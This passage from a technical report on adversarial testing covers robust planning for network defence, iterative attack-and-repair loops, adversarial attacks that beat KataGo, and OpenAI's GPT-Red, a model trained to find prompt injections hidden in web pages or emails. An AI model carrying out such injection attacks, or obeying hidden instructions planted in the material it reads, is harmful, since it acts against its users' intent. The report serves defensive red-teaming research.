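When testers have measured a rate, the number of observations can determine the width of the range. Suppose they saw 2 breaches in 20 trials. The exact 95% interval for p runs from 1.2% to 31.7%. In the worst case, passive monitoring loses 15.8 points and active defence loses 11.2, so the company should choose active defence. If they saw 10 breaches in 100 trials, the observed rate would still be 10%, but the interval would narrow to between 4.9% and 17.6%. Passive monitoring would then lose 8.8 points in the worst case and active defence 9.8, so the company should choose passive monitoring.

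Grand-Clément gives the general rule that if the set has a 95% chance of containing the true model, the guaranteed value has at least a 95% chance of holding. This is because the value under any model in the set can't be lower than the value under the worst one. But the 95% must apply to the whole set. If 1,000 separate ranges each had a 95% chance of containing its true value, some would almost certainly miss. A standard correction allows each range a miss rate of only 0.005%, making the ranges roughly twice as wide.

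Statistical intervals account only for chance variation in the trials that were run, so twenty trials against a scripted attacker give little information about the breach rate against a trained one. The designer therefore also needs to include the changes that succeeded in earlier tests. The detection rate could range from the simulator's 95% down to the stealthy exploit's 10%, and the range for false alerts could extend to the 3.3% that the cyber range produced with simulated staff present.

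Each model added to the set makes the worst case worse, so it helps to plan with sets of several sizes and record where the chosen policy changes. In the company's case, the decision changes at 0.2, so more trials are most useful when the interval includes that value. The designer can also leave some test results out when building the set, then check whether they fall inside it.

### Breaking ties between equal worst cases

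A wide set of possible models can make several policies look equally good. Suppose a contractor offers to handle everything for a fixed 11 points. If p ranges from 0.05 to 0.3, the contract and active defence both lose 11 points in the worst case. A method that compares only worst cases could therefore return either, even though active defence loses fewer points at every value of p below 0.3.

*Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule for such ties. One policy strictly dominates another if it does at least as well under every model in the set and better under at least one. A policy is best-effort if no other policy strictly dominates it. The method looks for a best-effort policy among those with the best worst case, and the paper proves that one always exists for sets that are independent between states.

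The example has two states, and only the second pays a reward. From the first state, one action reaches the second with probability ξ and the other with probability 2ξ, where ξ lies between 0 and 0.5. In the worst case, ξ is 0, so neither action reaches the second state and every policy earns nothing. For any other ξ, the action with probability 2ξ is better. With γ = 0.9 and ξ = 0.5, always choosing it earns about 6.2 points, compared with 4.5 for the other action.

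The method first finds all the policies with the best worst case, then chooses among them by their best case. If a tie remains, it compares how quickly their values improve as the model moves away from the worst case. In a test on grids where a moving agent could slip, every move had two versions with the same worst-case chance of slipping, but one could turn out better. PRISM, a widely used program for analysing MDPs, chose the better version in 21% to 90% of states, depending largely on which version the input file listed first. With the best-case step added, it chose the better version in every state. The extra step roughly doubled the running time on small grids and added about 11% on grids with 10,000 states.

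The rule applies only to exact ties. If the contractor asked for 10.99 points instead of 11, the contract would have the better worst case and win, even though active defence costs less for nearly every p in the range. Scores estimated from simulations are never that precise, so a tester could reasonably treat policies as tied when their worst cases differ by less than the sampling error.

### The cost of preparing for the worst

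A more basic objection is that worst-case planning does worse in ordinary conditions. When p is 0.1, the company loses 9 points a month with active defence instead of 5. Suppose p is 0.3 in some months and 0.1 in the rest. Active defence saves 4 points in a bad month and wastes 4 in a normal one, so it lowers the average loss only if more than half the months are bad. The company may still want active defence if a single breach could ruin it, but in that case 50 points probably understates the harm of a breach.

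A planner who minimised the largest regret over the same range would instead choose passive monitoring. Passive monitoring loses at most 4 points more than the better choice, at p = 0.3, while active defence loses up to 6 more, at p = 0.05.

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks*, raise the objection for learned policies whose attacker alters what they observe. They note that real attacks are often weaker than the worst case, because the attacker may have to get past well-protected sensors and the best attack is hard to learn. They therefore keep several policies instead of one. During training, their method looks for policies that no mixture of the others matches against every attacker. In use, it picks one at random for each episode, favoring those that have scored well. It doesn't switch mid-episode, because combining two good policies can produce a bad one. In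 tests on simulated robots, they report better results with and without attacks.

The theory behind the method is less encouraging for network defence. Liu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always achieve low regret compared with every possible policy. Compared with the best of K stored policies, the average regret over T episodes is at most

2H √(K log K / T)

where H is the number of steps per episode and each step earns at most 1 point. With five policies, this limit is 18% of the maximum score after 1,000 episodes, and it takes about 322,000 episodes to fall to 1%. The method may learn much faster than that in practice. But if each episode is a real intrusion, an organisation would not see enough of them for the guarantee to mean much.

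### Updating the model during operation

A defender can also learn which model is correct while it works. Grand-Clément gives an example in which one of two actions always leads to a reward and the other never does, but the planner doesn't know which. The best fixed policy chooses by coin toss every time, and with γ = 0.9 its guaranteed return is 2.37. A policy that tosses once and then sticks with whichever action the result showed to be right raises the guarantee to 4.29. This advantage disappears if the set of possible models also includes one in which each action works half the time, because under that model there is nothing useful to learn. The guarantee then falls back to 2.37.

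The NotPetya attack of 2017 shows why a defender might need to revise its model. Researchers first took it for a version of the Petya ransomware, and many organisations responded as they would to ransomware. In fact its purpose was destruction, and the mistake delayed effective responses. Hammar, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures*, use this example to introduce a defender that updates its model. The work is also part of Hammar's doctoral thesis, *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2024), whose earlier chapters assume that the defender's model is correct. At each step, the defender does the following:

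1. It multiplies the probability of each candidate model by how likely that model made the latest alerts, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.
2. It draws one candidate at random according to these probabilities.
3. It uses that candidate to predict the attacker's behaviour and future costs.
4. It looks a few steps ahead and takes the action that would be best if the candidate were true.

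In one experiment, an attacker's activity was at first three times as likely as an ordinary client's to trigger a medium-priority alert (30% against 10%). After step 50, the probabilities were reversed. A defender that didn't update its model would still treat these alerts as evidence of an attack, when they had become evidence of ordinary client activity.

The researchers compared the updating defender with Snort, a common intrusion-detection program, on a digital twin with 64 servers. One version of Snort blocked traffic that raised high-priority alerts, and another blocked traffic that raised medium-priority alerts. The updating defender and the high-priority version blocked the least client traffic, while the updating defender and the medium-priority version blocked the most attack traffic. The result is good, but the defender started with exactly two candidate models, one correct before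 the change and the other correct after it, so its designers had already described the change it had to recognise.

The thesis also covers a case in which none of the defender's candidate models was correct. The defender considered success rates from 0 to 0.8 for the attacker's attempts, but every attempt succeeded. Its beliefs settled on the candidates that best fitted what it observed. Hammar and colleagues prove that this happens under certain conditions if the true model stays fixed. When the number of clients changed at every step, the beliefs didn't settle. In their simulations, the defender's costs rose with the distance between its beliefs and the true model.

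The candidate that fits best may not be the best one for making decisions. The proof measures fit by how well a candidate predicts the defender's observations in situations the defender has already met. A candidate could predict ordinary alerts well and still be wrong about the rare attack that causes most of the damage. The update also can't add an attack that every candidate omits, because it only redistributes probability among the candidates the designer supplied.

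Updating also takes time. With two candidates for the number of clients, the beliefs took 18 steps to settle, or nine minutes at the twin's 30 seconds per step. *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (2026) describes a planner that infers the attack sequence from its observations, then plans a recovery to minimise the expected cost under the model that sequence implies. A wrong inference can therefore lead to a poor plan even if the planner's calculations are correct.

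An attacker can try to cause such errors, for example by behaving mildly until the defender believes that attacks rarely succeed. Hammar and colleagues partly allow for this by assuming that the attacker knows the defender's beliefs. Testers should make the same assumption. They should also train the attacker against a defender whose rule for updating beliefs is frozen but whose beliefs still change during the attack, as they would for any defender that has a memory.

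## Retraining on the attacks found and attacking again

A defender that updates its beliefs still can't prepare for an attack its designers never listed. Once a test has found such an attack, the designers can add it to the training and repair the defender. The repaired defender then needs a new test, so the work becomes a loop:

1. Add the new attacker to the training mix, next to the original scripted attackers and any found in earlier rounds.
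2. Retrain the defender, then freeze it.
3. Run it against all the old attackers, to check that the repair worked and that the defender still does its ordinary job.
4. Train new attackers against the repaired defender. Start at least one from the attacker that won last time and at least one from scratch.
5. If a new attacker wins, return to step 1.

KEEP's retraining in CAGE 2 ended at step 3. Step 4 starts from both last round's winning attacker and an untrained one because the two tend to find different weaknesses. The winner can already carry out an intrusion and may need only a small change to succeed again, but it may keep refining the same method. The untrained attacker takes longer but is freer to find a different one.

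Each new attack also needs a run with the defence switched off. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) describes eight rounds of attack and defence on simulated driving software and a simulated humanoid robot. In the humanoid tests, the researchers excluded any attack that failed to disrupt the undefended robot, so they didn't credit the defence with stopping it. In the driving tests, new attacks beat earlier defences, later repairs restored some of the lost protection, and some failures persisted. Each platform had only one run, so the results don't show how typical this pattern is.

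### Why the old attackers give a training score

The four-machine network shows how retraining can work completely against one attacker and do nothing against the next. Suppose the attacker strikes the server and workstation 1 on each of 100 steps. Policy A, which restores workstations first, loses 1,000 points. The designers retrain A against this attacker, and it learns one exception, which is to restore the server when the server and workstation 1 are the only machines with alarms. Its loss falls to 100 points, the lowest any policy could achieve, because two strikes and one restoration always leave at least one machine compromised.

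An attacker that strikes workstation 2 instead of workstation 1 still takes 1,000 points. Seven combinations of compromised workstations can accompany a compromised server, and the repair covers one. Policy B always restores the server first, which covers all seven, but it also loses exactly 100 points to the attacker used for the repair.

A score against that attacker is therefore a training score. A bad score shows that the repair failed, but a good score could come from either a narrow repair or a general one.

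### How a weak player beat KataGo

The longest record of repeated repair and attack comes from Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones and capture groups of each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest openly available Go program, learned by playing against itself. It chooses moves with a neural network and a search through possible continuations. Researchers measure the search in visits per move, and more visits make KataGo stronger.

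Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo. They could run its network on any position but couldn't see its weights. The attacker first played older versions of KataGo, then faced newer versions and more search as its win rate rose.

Their first attacker beat KataGo playing without search in 99.9% of games by tricking it into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. They then added a hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The same attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version.

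An attacker trained against the repaired KataGo found a different weakness. In this "cyclic" attack, the attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a smaller group, then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically rates its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The attack didn't depend on the added rule. Against the unmodified KataGo at 4,096 visits, which the researchers estimate is much stronger than the best human players, the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games. At 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end home hardware, it still won 72% of 50 games.

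The attacker plays Go badly. *Human games*, a web page that accompanies the study, records two games in which a novice on the research team beat the attacker by 65.5 and 36.5 points. The attacker was at a slight disadvantage because it predicted his moves as if he were KataGo, but the researchers doubt that better predictions would have changed the result. An expert on the team learned the attack from the game records and used it to win 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on a public Go server.

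The rules never changed during these attacks, and the attacker could only place stones or pass. KataGo had the exact rules and a full view of the board. The assumption that self-play had covered the opponents that matter was wrong. An opponent identical to KataGo has little reason to try an attack that both misjudge, so self-play may never produce such an attack. In this report's terms, this is an in-model failure, and a perfect simulator would not have prevented it.

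### Training on hand-made positions

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting some self-play games, at first 0.08% of them, from positions where a cyclic attack was already under way. By May 2023, the new network won all 50 test games against the original attacker, even at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against the network at 4,096 visits.

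Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, continued the contest with two later networks. The longer version of their paper, *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), gives the cost of each attack in days of work for one V100 graphics processor (GPU-days):

| KataGo network | Attack | KataGo's visits | Attacker's wins | Extra training, GPU-days | Attacker's total training as a share of KataGo's |
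|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 2,223 | 10% |
| May 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 1,155 | 13% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 1,098 | 13% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | same attacker | 13% |
| December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% | about 1,700 | 6% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 293 | 9% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | same attacker | 9% |

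"Extra training" doesn't count the training of the earlier attacker that each one started from. Wang and colleagues originally put the first attacker's training at 14% of KataGo's, and the 10% figure uses a later estimate of KataGo's training.

Training for the gift attack started from a much earlier version of the attacker, which hadn't yet learned the cyclic attack. The gift attack tricks KataGo into giving away two stones in a position where the rules then forbid KataGo from recapturing. It works less well when KataGo searches more, but it shows the value of not starting every attacker from the last successful one.

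The May 2024 network shows why testing a repaired network only against the attackers used in its training can be misleading. In February 2024, the developer had added positions from the two attackers that beat the December network. Against the May network, the cyclic attacker's win rate fell from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker's fell from 91% to zero in 200 games. But another 293 GPU-days of training, less than 1% of the compute used to train the network itself, produced a cyclic attacker that won 75% of games.

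Wang and colleagues had suggested that much more training of this kind might eventually make KataGo impractical to exploit. The table shows no sign of this, since the network with the most such training took the least extra work to exploit. The comparison isn't exact, because the attackers followed different training schedules, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that the schedule against the December network was inefficient.

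### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues also ran the whole loop themselves. In each round, they trained the defender on a mixture of 18% games against the latest attacker and 82% self-play, then trained the attacker against the result. The costs were very uneven:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence, GPU-days | 61 | 16 | 10 | 8 | 12 | 38 | 20 | 32 | 85 | 282 |
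| Attack, GPU-days | 238 | 439 | 273 | 1,195 | 862 | 304 | 491 | 308 | 1,005 | 5,114 |

Training the attackers took about 18 times as much computing as retraining the defenders. Each defender, using 256 visits, quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the attacker it trained on, and it still beat the attackers from earlier rounds. But the final attacker won 59% of games against the final defender when the defender used 4,096 visits, and 42% when it used 65,536. That attacker had trained only against versions using up to 512 visits.

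All nine attackers used cyclic attacks, which differed in details such as the size of the ring and the shape of the group inside it. These details matter little to people, who can stop all the attacks by capturing the inner group first. The defenders learned each variation without learning the general idea, much as policy A learned one exception instead of a better rule.

The attackers in rounds 5, 6 and 8 did badly against the defenders they were trained to beat once those defenders used 16 or more visits. If the researchers had stopped after one of those rounds, the defender would have looked robust. But the attacker from round 9 also beat all the earlier defenders, even at 4,096 visits, so those defenders were already vulnerable. The earlier searches had probably become stuck on attacks that only partly worked.

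The repairs also seem to have made the defender worse at ordinary Go. At 4,096 visits each, the original KataGo network won 66% of games against the final defender, even though the original was still vulnerable to the cyclic attack. KEEP similarly lost a few points against its old attackers after retraining. Step 3 of the loop should therefore include ordinary opponents as well as attackers that have beaten the defender before.

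### Changing the network's design

KataGo's convolutional networks combined information from small neighbouring areas of the board. This design was a plausible cause of the weakness, because a ring of stones can stretch across much of the board. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimate that the program plays at the level of top humans when given 32,768 visits.

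The original cyclic attacker, which had never played against this program, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After further training, the attacker won 78% at 65,536 visits. The weakness therefore doesn't require a convolutional design, which leaves self-play or deep learning more generally as likely causes.

The extra training for this attack took about 410 GPU-days, compared with 563 for the defender, which had trained far less than KataGo. The attacker's total training came to 467% of the defender's, but most of that went into the original attacker.

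Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025) had more success with a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers, described in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. Using 24 games from the original cyclic attacker, they report that the attack probability fell from 70.4% to 23.9%. That attacker was trained to beat KataGo, so the improvement is against a fixed attack. KataGo's record suggests that a new attacker could reverse much of that improvement.

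KataGo itself has since moved to transformers. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, credits the new network with stronger analysis and fewer misread fights. But playing strength didn't protect the earlier networks. The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so their results can't show whether the current one is safer.

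### Training against a growing population

A loop with one attacker and one defender can also repeat itself without improving the defender. Suppose a network has three servers, X, Y and Z. Each day the attacker picks one server and the defender watches one, and the defender loses 10 points if the attacked server is unwatched. A defender that always watches X loses to an attack on Y. If retraining against that attack teaches it always to watch Y, the next attacker switches to X. Each retrained defender stops the previous attack but still loses 10 points a day to the next one.

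Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a family of methods that both Go studies suggest as an alternative, avoid this by keeping all the old policies. One round works as follows:

1. Play every defender on file against every attacker on file, and record the average scores in a table.
2. Calculate the mix of defenders with the best guaranteed score against the attackers in the table, and the attackers' best mix against those defenders.
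3. Train a new attacker against the defenders' mix and a new defender against the attackers' mix. These training runs are the "response oracles".
4. Add both to the files and repeat, until neither new policy does better than the current mixes.

In the example, suppose the files contain attacks on X and Y and defenders that watch X and Y. The best mix watches each half the time and loses 5 points on average. The next trained attacker attacks Z and takes 10 points. Once the files include this attacker and a defender that watches Z, the best mix watches each server a third of the time and loses about 6.7 points. No attacker can take more than that, so the method stops. A useful measure of progress is the difference between what the newest attacker takes and the current mix's average loss against the attacks already in the files. This difference is 5 points in the first round and zero in the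 second.

For network defence, the files could start with B-line, Meander and one defender trained against each. The mixed training in MiniCAGE used a fixed share of each attacker, whereas PSRO computes the shares from the table and may drop attackers that the current defenders already handle well. If the finished defender is a mix of policies, it should choose one at the start of each episode and use it throughout.

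The method takes a lot of computation. With ten policies on each side, the table has 100 entries, each of which needs many episodes, and every round adds two training runs. The stopping test is also only as good as the search for new attackers. And PSRO may not solve the problem seen in Go, where the defenders kept their defences against the old attackers but failed to generalise from them. Tseng and colleagues suggest that PSRO might find attacks like the cyclic one automatically, but they didn't test it.

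### GPT-Red

The largest experiment with a population uses language models. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) introduced an OpenAI model of the same name in July 2026, trained to find prompt injections. These are instructions hidden in material such as a web page or an email, which trick an AI system into doing something its user didn't ask for. GPT-Red earns a reward when a valid attack succeeds, and the defenders earn one for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. Training GPT-Red took about as much computing as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent main models.

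The researchers also tried training only the attacker. It did better against the defender it trained on but worse against defenders it hadn't trained against, and it was more likely to settle on one kind of attack. They give no figures for this result. In preliminary experiments where the attacker and a single defender both learned, the attacker also often settled on one kind of attack. Training against several defenders with different strengths encouraged it to look for each one's weakness. In a run with nine frozen defenders, attacks that beat one often failed against others.

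These results support training one attacker against many defenders if the aim is to find a wide range of attacks for the next round of retraining. A tester who wants to know how badly one finished defender can fail still needs a specialist trained against that defender, even if it does poorly against others.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, then tested it on several kinds of material kept out of training. The researchers trained on the weaker half of one set of attacks and tested on the stronger half. They also held back one dataset from each area, such as web search, and all tasks in which the model works as a programming agent. GPT-5.6's success rate on these tests rose above 50%, reaching 89% on the best of them. In a separate exercise, GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and revise its attacks, and it succeeded less than 4% of the time.

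The 4% result is stronger evidence than a replay of old attacks would be, because GPT-Red could adapt to the defender's answers. But GPT-Red trained against models only up to GPT-5.5 and then supplied attacks for GPT-5.6's training, which makes it an old attacker from step 3 of the loop. An attacker trained against GPT-5.6 itself might do much better, as new attackers did against each repaired version of KataGo.

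### When to stop

The loop has no natural end, so the tester should set an attack budget before the first round: how many attackers to train, by which methods, for how long, and how much damage counts as a success. Otherwise the tester may be tempted to stop as soon as an attack fails. Judging by Go, the attack needs far more compute than the repair. The round 9 repair took 85 GPU-days. About 85 GPU-days into the attack, the researchers were still correcting training settings that had kept the attacker's progress from carrying over to the test. The attacker then trained for more than 900 further GPU-days.

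Lack of progress is also a poor reason to stop training an attacker early. The original cyclic attacker made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days, then suddenly found a method that worked against a KataGo with far more search, which nobody could have predicted from its earlier results.

When the budget runs out, the tester can report how much computing each successful attack took. Tseng and colleagues define a defender's training-compute robustness as the least computing needed to train an attacker that beats it a chosen share of the time, while using no more computing per move than the defender does. Any successful attack puts an upper limit on this figure, but testers can't establish a lower limit however many attacks fail. If each run takes 300 GPU-days and one in five succeeds, a success takes an expected 1,500 GPU-days, so the report should count the failed runs too.

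The computing needed to break a defender also depends on what the attacker already has. Breaking the final defender in the nine-round experiment took 26% of the defender's total computing, counting all the earlier attackers, but only about 4% for someone who already had the attacker from round 8. An outsider would have neither that attacker nor the earlier defenders to practise on. Both figures belong in the report because the 26% figure applies only if the old attackers are kept secret.

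Some attackers should stay out of training. Tseng and colleagues trained two such attackers against their final defender, without using the attackers or defenders from the nine rounds. At 512 visits, these won 81% and 91% of games, with 5% and 9% of the defender's computing. At 4,096 visits, they won only 4% and 5%. The attacker from round 9 won 59% at that setting, so testing with only the two new attackers might have made the defender seem safe with enough search. Attackers kept out of training are therefore a useful check on the others but can't replace them. Once the designers use one to repair the defender, it becomes a training attacker and they need a new one.

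If new attackers keep beating the defender, its owner can limit what it is trusted to do. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that rewrites prompt injections until they get past a given defence, supports this approach. It can repeat this search against a detector retrained on its attacks. The most robust defences it tested, CaMeL and ROPE, restrict where the inputs to each of the system's actions may come from, rather than trying to recognise malicious text. For example, they can prevent a payment's account number from coming from a web page.

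Designers could cap how many machines a network defender may disable at once and require a person's approval before it shuts down a critical server. On the cyber range described earlier, one policy did more damage by disabling machines than the attacker did, and a cap might have prevented much of that loss. Such limits can work very well against a particular failure. The rule against early passing stopped KataGo's first attacker in every game, but it did not affect the cyclic attack.

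A limit can also give the attacker something new to exploit. An intruder could set off false alarms until the defender reaches its limit, then attack a machine the defender is no longer allowed to isolate. The next round's attackers should therefore train against the defender with its limits in place.
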